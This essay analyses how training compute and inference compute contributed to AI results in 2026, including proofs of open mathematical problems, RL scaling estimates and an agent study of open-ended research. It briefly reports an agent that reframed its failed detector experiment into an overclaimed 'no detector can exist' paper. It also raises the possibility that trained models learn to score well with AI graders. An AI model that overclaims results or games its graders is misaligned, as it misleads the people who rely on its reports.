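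Unreadable papers can become readable fairly quickly. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which rules out a class of large quantum speedups. The company produced the proof using its own software with an internal Claude model. By the time Aaronson wrote about the result, experts had understood it and four of them had written a clear exposition. An anonymous early-career mathematician, also in Planet Musings, says GPT does a "phenomenal job" of explaining proofs step by step when asked.

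That kind of help may not be enough when hundreds of papers arrive at once. Strassler thinks there are too few experts to check and condense them all, and he calls most of the October papers "pretty useless" in their present form. His complaint and Bessis's argument about understanding could both be right even if returns to compute are strong. Collas (2026) also distinguishes a stock of results from the understanding that people have to rebuild from it.

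### Knowing that a solution exists

In December 2025 two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to write prompts that made a problem seem easier than it was. The mathematics and the model's parameters stayed the same, so this informal observation suggests that a failed attempt can partly reflect what the prompt says about the problem.

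The same issue arises when an older model reproduces a newer one's result. Suppose a model from before Astra can also prove that non-sofic groups exist, once people know that this is provable. That would not by itself show that Astra added little or that the older model had the ability all along, because the older model's user would have three advantages that OpenAI did not have at first.

A later user would know which problem to choose. In October OpenAI's model produced claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so someone who knew in advance which ones it could solve would have needed about an eleventh of the attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said, in remarks quoted by Zvi, that the company had tried other major problems in August without success, and a later user could skip those too.

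The user would also know which side of the question to work on. A team that thinks a conjecture is 95% likely to be true might spend one in twenty of its attempts looking for a counterexample. If it learns that a counterexample exists, it can spend all its attempts looking for one and search twenty times as intensively for the same money. Similarly, anyone who learns that a non-sofic group exists has no reason to keep trying to prove that all groups are sofic.

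Finally, knowing that a solution exists would give the user a reason to persist. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who doubts that there is a solution may stop after ten attempts, long before success becomes likely. The knowledge itself does not raise the 1%, although a more confident prompt might.

An older model's later success would therefore show that it could have found the proof under favourable conditions, but not that it would have discovered it with the same amount of compute. The success would also show that the model's earlier failures were poor evidence of a limit on its ability. Both conclusions depend on the user having told the model only that a solution exists. If the prompt hints at the construction, or the model can look up the published proof, the success shows much less.

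The Navier–Stokes case shows how difficult this is to establish. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. These rumours and a large improvement in its own model encouraged it to set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. NPR estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices, and the whole effort $15–20 million. Buckmaster believes OpenAI had also learned something about his and Alpöge's approach, which the company denies.

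If OpenAI knew only the rumours, those rumours influenced where it directed its compute, but the agents still had to find the proof. If the approach had also leaked, the agents may have needed far less search than an independent discovery would take. Rumours alone were not enough for every problem, since Navier–Stokes was the only Millennium problem for which OpenAI announced a solution in September.

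Benchmarks made from problems that mathematicians have solved, but whose solutions are not yet published, have a milder version of this issue. The model doesn't see the answer, but the organisers know that one exists and roughly how long the proof is. A model that solves most of these problems may do considerably worse, with the same compute, on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

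## How much does training contribute beyond longer thinking?

The models that settled open problems in 2026 had better training than their predecessors, and their developers also let them work for longer. Forecasters need to know how much each contributed, because a laboratory pays for training once but for longer thinking on every problem.

### Trading one kind of compute for the other

A model with less training can match the score of one that has had more training and answers quickly, if it works for longer. An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score, with both plotted on logarithmic axes. Along the middle of the curve, more of one makes up for less of the other. Near the ends, adding more of one barely reduces the amount needed of the other, so the curve runs almost parallel to the axes and looks like an L.

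Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* how far several techniques allow training compute and inference compute to be exchanged at equal performance. The table shows some of the largest exchanges they found.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times more | 5 times less |
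| Repeated attempts, with only a few answers checked | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated attempts, with every answer checked cheaply | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that extra attempts can substitute for far more training when checking answers takes little compute, which is encouraging for mathematics that Lean can verify. But they had low confidence in this estimate, because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

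In programs that play the board game Hex by searching ahead, about 40 times as much search could replace ten times as much training at a low standard of play. Close to perfect play, more search could no longer replace training, and the best programs needed both.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found similar L-shaped curves among recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25 times) more inference, but his token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less computation per token. If the developers had followed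 the Chinchilla law, 14 times the tokens would take about 4.5 times the inference compute. Newer designs may also account for part of the difference, since the comparison is between different released models.

His comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b is cleaner, since OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks. Two models are weak evidence, but training may make longer thinking more productive on hard problems. If so, longer thinking is a poor substitute for training.

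Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that inference compute can often be traded for training compute over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. A problem outside this range would need a better-trained model, however much inference compute a laboratory used.

### Training a model that will make many attempts

A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem should train it differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts *k* to the Chinchilla law:

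*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *G*/*k*<sup>γ</sup>

Here *L* is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Making *k* attempts takes about 2*Nk* operations per answer token, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same inference budget. By this formula, it is better to overtrain, or train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law.

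Roberts and colleagues tested this on more than 100 models with up to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every model had the same training budget and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3% with about two attempts. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on 12 times as much text, could make 27 attempts within the same inference budget and scored 49.9%. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

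The team chose tasks simple enough for such small models. On one set of school science questions, both kinds of model solved almost none (0.14% and 0.07%), so the experiment gives little evidence about problems on which success is rare. The formula also assumes that training does not change how much extra attempts help, while in Levi's theory they help more when training is better.

A model may also need a minimum size to be useful. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size cannot learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data. On a deep problem, using a smaller model could lose more ability than the extra attempts recover.

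### Where the first reasoning models' gains came from

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord argues that the first reasoning models improved mostly because they reasoned for longer. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and estimated what it would have scored with as few tokens as the base model. He attributed any improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer reasoning.

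| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to training, using the same data. They measured training's contribution by turning off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning. As they acknowledged, the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model with reasoning off, so their estimate for training includes some of the gain from longer reasoning.

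Ord's split of the gains between training and longer thinking depends on which he counts first. On MATH, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. If the base model would have gained only 5 points from 30 times as many tokens, training would account for the other 29 of the 34 points gained at the longer length. Ord's figures show that users have to pay for long reasoning to get most of the benefit, but they don't show that training contributed little.

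Redwood Research would instead judge the source of a gain by comparing AI costs with human costs. If a new model performs better at the same fraction of human cost, Redwood does not attribute the gain to inference scaling.

### The price of more reinforcement learning

Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates how much compute further gains from reinforcement learning would require. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

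OpenAI's later models fit this estimate. Across the training of o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy from about 26% to 88%. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor on two other benchmarks, but Ord had to guess how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had received.

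Reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute while it used far less than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Ord's example, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

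Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumes that 1,000 times as much inference is worth 100 times as much pre-training, and that reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, Villalobos and Atkinson gave a range of 100 to 1,000 times as much inference to match that increase in pre-training. The lower end would reduce Ord's estimate to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is still far too expensive once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost.

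Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because it extracts very little information from each hour of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which introduces Ord's argument, estimates that it extracts 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less than pre-training does. In pre-training, every token of text corrects the model's prediction, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single signal of whether its answer was right.

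A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the model nearly always fails. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and if one in a million succeeds, about 0.00002 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore gets the least information per attempt from the problems the model fails most often.

This explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but not why its returns fall off faster than inference's. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times the compute to learn the same amount, its curve would shift along the compute axis without changing slope. The slope would worsen only if the model learned less from each unit of compute as training went on, which could happen because its attempts tend to get longer.

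### What later models say about Ord's estimate

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the evidence on reinforcement learning was thin. It objected that OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. However, Ord had already found a version of the charts with relative compute figures, which confirms the scale he used.

Epoch AI's better objection is that new algorithms can change how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. One newer method improved performance more than twice as much per tenfold increase as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If the largest models benefited equally, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rather than a 10,000-fold one.

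Later models also reach a given score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Google's Deep Think had made an even larger saving on Olympiad problems by January 2026.

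These savings don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because developers also changed other parts of their models and methods. The first model to solve a harder problem may still need very long reasoning.

### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and comparing the results.

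Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises the rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 400 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages about 99%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models in 2025, as Vladimir Nesov describes in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. The crossing point barely moved when the team varied the algorithm or trained for 450 steps instead of 150, and more training sometimes lowered it. Nesov also cites an experiment in which 1,000 worked solutions were enough to bring a model roughly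 to the level of models trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it already had much of the ability.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reported the opposite. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. The trained model outperformed its starting model at many values of *k*, including on some tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the starting model did worst.

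The two studies may be compatible, because the Nvidia team trained its model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Neither study can prove that an ability was absent before training, since a model that fails a few hundred times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt.

Training can be very valuable even if it only makes a model more likely to succeed at something it could already do. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to 1%, the model needs about one ten-thousandth as many attempts, which would save a laboratory money on inference.

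However, reinforcement learning can reward only successes that occur during training. A model that solves a hard problem once in a million attempts would rarely be rewarded for it, so it has to learn from easier problems and apply the lessons to harder ones. The disagreement matters for deep problems mainly because nobody knows how far those lessons carry over.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled how much training contributes beyond longer thinking. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference could achieve before, including many of METR's, but it gives no pass@k comparison. Levi found that training could steepen the gains from repeated attempts, but his language model learned by imitating worked solutions. The decisive test for the year's mathematical results would be to give the base models behind Astra and Claude very large numbers of attempts at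 the same problems, which outsiders can't do without access to those models.

### Which training problems help?

The choice of training problems also affects how much a model gains from thinking longer. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied this in a mathematical model where the task is to work out the hidden weights in a linear formula from examples. Each direction in the data represents a skill. In simplified form, *k* steps of reasoning multiply the squared error in a skill by

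(1 − *x*)<sup>2*k*</sup>

where *x* compares how much the test requires the skill with how well the training data covered it. When *x* is 0.5, each step halves the error. When *x* is 3, because training largely neglected the skill, each step doubles it. Longer reasoning then makes the answer worse.

According to the theory, training tasks should be diverse, relevant to the target and hard. When the target is hard, at least half of the training should go to hard tasks. The theory also predicts that a model can reach the same error with fewer examples in each training prompt if it takes more reasoning steps. The team confirmed this prediction on small models.

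They then tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy to find greatest common divisors and another to find the roots of polynomials. Both copies and the original model were then tested on greatest common divisors. For answers of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, accuracy was 38.4% for the copy trained on divisors, 27.2% for the original model, and 20.8% for the copy trained on polynomials. For shorter answers, the polynomial training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

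Javanmard and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is harmful when training has not covered the necessary skills. Their test supports this less strongly than their theory does, because they grouped answers by the length each model happened to produce. As with the uncontrolled runs in Gema and colleagues' study, a model may have written more because the question was harder.

If the theory holds for large models, training on a wide range of hard problems should help with open problems that combine familiar skills. Such training is less likely to help with a problem that needs an idea missing from the training data.

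### Five models with the same budget

The official run of FrontierMath Erdős gave five models the same spending limit on each problem. Astra solved two problems, while the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

A difference of two problems is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If all five models were equally good, and each of the two problems were solved by one of them at random, the same model would solve both one time in five. A model with Astra's overall success rate, 2 in 68, would score zero about 13% of the time.

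Astra's successes were probably not luck, because it solved both problems on every attempt. But we can't infer from this how far behind the other models were, because a model with a 50% chance on each problem would still fail both a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts by every model at the same problems would be much more informative than one attempt each.

Equal spending also does not mean equal compute. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, and companies set prices for commercial as well as technical reasons. Even if Astra had a clear lead, we could not tell whether the lead came from more pre-training, more reinforcement learning or better methods.

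### How long can training compute keep growing?

Epoch AI bases its forecast to 2030 on compute. It argues that the most important new algorithms are those that let developers use more compute, and that developers can use inference compute to generate training data when human text runs short. Its 2025 report projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models at the time, on clusters costing about $200 billion. That increase is larger than what Villalobos and Atkinson thought longer inference could replace on most tasks.

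Epoch AI's method can only extend existing trends. Proving new theorems was not yet a trend in 2025, so extrapolation could not have predicted the proofs of 2026. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. More compute is therefore not the only reason agents can do more.

Nesov expects a slowdown after about 2028 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He calculates that the compute of leading training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies kept spending more. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks investors would not pay without such a success. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and it would take until 2050 to repeat the roughly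 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028.

Nesov also expects text to run short. A model trained on the largest 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens. If developers had only 100 trillion, they would have to train on each one 14 times. Repeated text works almost as well as new text for up to about five passes, and then the benefit shrinks. Finally, if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pre-training has already created, it cannot make up for slower progress in pre-training.

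A commenter on Nesov's post thought compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year because chip production would keep expanding. The same 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years. Another commenter expected AI progress to lag behind compute, so a slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

Nesov's cost forecast for 2030 is nearly four times Epoch AI's. If Nesov is right, laboratories would depend more on better methods and longer thinking to solve harder problems, but longer thinking can replace training only within a limited range.

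## Does compute still help where no checker can judge the answer?

Lean checks proofs automatically, so a laboratory can make thousands of attempts at a proof and discard the failures without anyone reading them. Few other kinds of intellectual work have such a checker. No program can settle whether a legal opinion is sound or whether an experiment was worth running. In these fields, extra attempts help only if a less reliable judge, usually an expert or another model, can pick out the good ones.

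### What an unreliable judge does to extra attempts

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is right, and that a judge accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million attempts, the judge would accept all 1,000 right answers and about 9,990 of the 999,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have only about a 9% chance of being right. Ten million attempts would produce ten times as many accepted answers of both kinds, and that chance would stay the same.

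More generally, if a share *p* of attempts is right and the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more compute cannot make an accepted answer more trustworthy. The difficulty of the problem, however, matters a great deal:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the judge accepts 1% of wrong ones | The same, if the judge accepts 0.01% of wrong ones |
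|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A judge that works well on a benchmark can therefore be nearly useless on harder problems, even if it spots wrong answers equally well on both.

An expert could read everything the judge accepts. At a day per answer, finding a right one would take about 11 days if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but about 10,000 days, or 40 working years, if one in a million does. Cheaper compute would not shorten the reading time.

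A second judge with the same error rate would cut the 9,990 wrong answers to about 100 only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If the second judge also accepted half of them, about 5,000 would remain, and only 17% of the accepted answers would be right. Two copies of the same model are likely to share many errors.

Unreliable judges do much less harm when they check short pieces of work. If each segment of a long problem has a 50% chance of being correct, a judge that accepts 1% of bad segments lets through about one bad segment for every hundred good ones. Ten accepted segments are all correct about 91% of the time. With a hundred segments, the chance falls to 37%, so very long projects still need a better judge.

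Taking the most common answer from many attempts requires no checker, but adding attempts can make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over thousands of attempts will almost always pick that wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, warn that too much sampling can lead language models to a worse answer.

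### When checking is easier than answering

An imperfect judge can still be worth the compute it uses. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web for obscure facts. In one question, the agent must identify a video game from 1992 using several clues about the other games in its series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but checking a proposed game against the clues takes only a few.

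The team ran three open models on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of this kind, and made 32 attempts at each question.

| Model | Questions with at least one right answer | Questions where the majority answer was right | Average tool calls to find an answer | Average tool calls to check one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 74% | 22% | 32 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | 67% | 41% | 75 | 18 |
| K2 | 43% | 15% | 28 | 11 |

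The models often found the right answer but failed to recognise it. The team then instructed the search agent to act as a verifier, which looked up whether a proposed answer met the conditions and gave a confidence score. Raising GLM-4.5's accuracy from 30% to 40% took about 500 extra tool calls through more searching, but only about 100 through checking. Longer searches had more limited returns. Telling GLM-4.5 to keep looking after its first answer raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%, but further repetition eventually lowered it.

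In these tests, the advantage of checking grew with difficulty. On GAIA, an easier benchmark, K2 needed almost as many calls to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2). If this pattern held for research problems, compute used for checking would become more valuable as problems got harder. But unlike BrowseComp questions, research questions rarely list the conditions their answers must meet.

Some questions have definite answers that a model cannot check at the time it responds. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) gives predicting future events as an example. Recalling facts from training poses a similar difficulty. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tested 14 reasoning models and found that more inference compute did not consistently improve accuracy and often led to more invented facts. The number of these errors depended largely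 on how readily the model answered instead of abstaining. Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, but it may make the model more likely to guess.

### Open-ended answers

Many useful answers can be judged better or worse, but not right or wrong. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Dadamy and Elafifi (2026) tested three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on open-ended prompts such as brainstorming and creative writing. They grouped up to 64 answers to each prompt by meaning and returned the most central answer of the largest group. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, but it raised scores on the open-ended prompts by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

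The open-ended answers were too similar for a vote to help. On a typical open-ended prompt, almost all 64 answers had the same meaning. A larger model from the same family also gave similar answers, but a version without instruction-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave varied ones. When Dadamy and Elafifi raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, the answers became more varied but worse, with a net loss of 0.64 points.

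These models are far smaller than the ones that settled open problems in 2026. A language model scored the answers, although its rankings agreed fairly well with those of two human graders. The method also favours typical answers. Voting is useful in arithmetic because correct attempts agree, but the best idea in a brainstorming session may appear only once.

Larger models have more difficulty selecting a good answer than generating a variety of answers. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model for law, tax and other professional work, compares several ways to use the same number of tokens on open-ended tasks. The best answer in a pool of attempts kept improving as the pool grew. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, were poor at finding it because their scores correlated only weakly with quality.

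The Thomson team uses "headroom" to mean the gap in score between an average answer and the best one in the pool. Selecting an answer with a reward model recovered about 15% of the headroom, and having the language model write a new answer from several candidates recovered about 40%. If an average answer scored 60 and the best scored 80, the selected answer would score about 63 and the newly written one about 68. Some of the headroom may be illusory, because when scores contain random error, the highest score in a pool rises as the pool grows, even if all the answers are equally good.

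Merging three candidate answers in one final pass raised scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points across eight sets of tasks. Doubling the budget from four passes to eight brought no further gain on four of the five sets where the team tried it. This plateau came much earlier than in mathematics with a perfect verifier, where Brown and colleagues saw gains continue up to 10,000 attempts.

In the same tests, further training raised scores slightly more than merging did. Across four sets of tasks, the original model averaged about 65 with a single answer and 71.2 with merging. After further training, the model averaged 71.9 with a single answer, using about a quarter of the inference compute that merging required. Merging the trained model's answers added only 2 more points. For this kind of work, a laboratory would do better to improve the model before using more compute on inference.

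An apparent gain from better search can also come from a difference in prompts. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) compared methods for planning workflows with GPT-4o-mini. A method that explored a tree of possibilities seemed to find better candidates than independent attempts, but independent attempts did as well when they used the same prompt.

### What agents did with an open research question

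In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers. One was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works on tables. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' own authors graded the results as conference reviewers would.

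Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

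Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither started again when its approach failed.

Another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think this may reflect a gap between generating research and judging it. They also acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

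The experiment therefore cannot show what the agents would have achieved if they had used all their compute well. One hint comes from a repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still produced a paper with no novel contribution and experiments that were too small. Longer thinking did help, though, since earlier trial runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning produced much worse writing and literature reviews. The team tentatively expects more reasoning at each step to help further, but not more time or money.

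Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

OpenAI gives a more favourable account of its own research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described in September how AI was speeding up that research, while its chief scientist warned of the dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown. However, TechRadar reported that OpenAI's agents could not finish most of the longer research tasks without help.

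Agents that need correction can still save a lot of time. If a researcher spends half an hour correcting an agent on an eight-hour task, the researcher's time falls by a factor of 16. But if an 80-hour task needs five hours of correction, human time still grows in proportion to task length, however cheap compute becomes. Nobody has published figures on how the need for correction grows on tasks lasting weeks.

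In the natural sciences, an experiment can often check a model's answer, but each check may be expensive. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 chemical compounds for $1 each, one of them works, and a laboratory test costs $1,000. Finding the one that works could take up to $1 million of testing. Making compute a thousand times cheaper would save less than $1,000, while a model that proposed a working compound once in 100 tries would save about $900,000. So when checking costs much more than generating, better training is worth more than extra attempts.

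### Choosing the question or the definition

The mathematical problems solved in 2026 had the advantage that someone had already stated them. Erdős and Riemann had judged their questions worth asking, and later mathematicians had agreed. A model that starts from such a question benefits from that judgement.

Lean offers little help with choosing questions or definitions. A program could generate and prove a million true statements about sums of particular numbers, and nobody would want to read them. Lean also accepts any definition that follows its rules, whether or not it is useful. Bessis's best theorem took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions, so a machine given those definitions would have had little left to do.

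More compute can still help with proposing questions. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that writes research proposals. In a controlled test on 40 papers, the researchers tried three limits on the number of turns the agents could take and kept the other settings fixed. Proposals scored higher when the limit was higher. Comparing ordinary runs would have hidden this effect, because difficult papers used more turns and received lower scores.

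In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents did badly when those hypotheses failed and they had to choose what to do next. One agent tried to design a detector from a model's internal signals. When six hand-designed tests found no advantage, it changed the question and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the human expert called "a huge leap".

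*Explore Before Committing* suggests spending compute earlier, while an agent can still compare several concrete directions and the evidence for each. That might have prevented the persona agent from settling so soon. But the agent would still need a way to tell which directions are promising, and the evidence may take months to arrive.

Researchers could build a rough checker for definitions by having a computer measure how much a new definition shortens existing proofs. A definition that shortens hundreds of them is probably useful, so a model could try thousands of definitions and keep the best. However, the model might find definitions that shorten old proofs but don't help with new ones. It can take a long time to learn whether an idea helps with new work. In Arana's account, the importance of Szemerédi's theorem became clear only over decades.

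### Will success in mathematics spread?

On the optimistic view, compute can still help in fields that have no proof checker like Lean. Programs can check parts of much open-ended work, such as whether the code runs or a cited source exists. For the rest, a laboratory can train a model on the scores of a judge that is imperfect but better than chance. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. If models become better judges as they improve, each generation could help train the next.

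There is some evidence that training with language models as judges works. *Thomson* trained its model partly this way. It split quality into separate criteria rather than asking a judge for one overall verdict, and checked claims against the cited documents. It also measured how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between answers, and rejected judges whose scores were mostly noise. After this and other training, the scores for the model's legal research reports rose from 0.71 to 0.87 for completeness and from 0.71 to 0.83 for factual support, on a scale from 0 to 1.

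Language models also graded those reports, so part of the gain may reflect learning to score well with such graders. In a separate blind comparison, lawyers preferred the system's answers to those of leading models in 54–64% of legal cases. Its lead was largest in completeness and usefulness. It was about level with the other models on legal soundness, which is harder to check. It also had legal research tools that the others lacked, so the preference doesn't show how much the training contributed.

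On the opposing side, Ord remarked in the forum discussion of his essays on scaling that reinforcement learning improves only a subset of abilities, namely those that have verifiable rewards and that AI companies care enough about to train heavily. He thinks inference scaling has the same limitation to a lesser degree. Benchmarks are therefore a weaker guide than they used to be to how good models are at everything else. The proofs of 2026 do not refute this, because mathematics is well inside that subset.

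*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. According to the essay, learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist. Simulations would not supply it either, partly because automated researchers could not evaluate success on tasks they do not yet understand.

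This argument is strongest for skills that depend on how people or institutions react, because a simulation is only as good as its model of those reactions. It is weaker for AI research, where agents can run many of the experiments themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had experimental results and critical reviews, but failed because they drew poor conclusions from them. Better training might correct that without any new source of data.

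80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. It describes the best attempts to measure the gap as odd experiments, including a real café and shop run by AI managers. A café's accounts show every month how it is doing financially, but it may take years to learn whether a new line of research was worth starting.

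The two sides disagree partly about speed. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that automating AI research would not *rapidly* lead to AI that is superhuman in every field. Under its argument, models could still learn other kinds of work by doing them, but only as fast as real results come in. One checker took just over three minutes to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a research programme takes ten years to judge, a laboratory could follow a thousand of them at once, but it would still wait ten years for the first results.

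## Which measurements would tell the possible cost curves apart?

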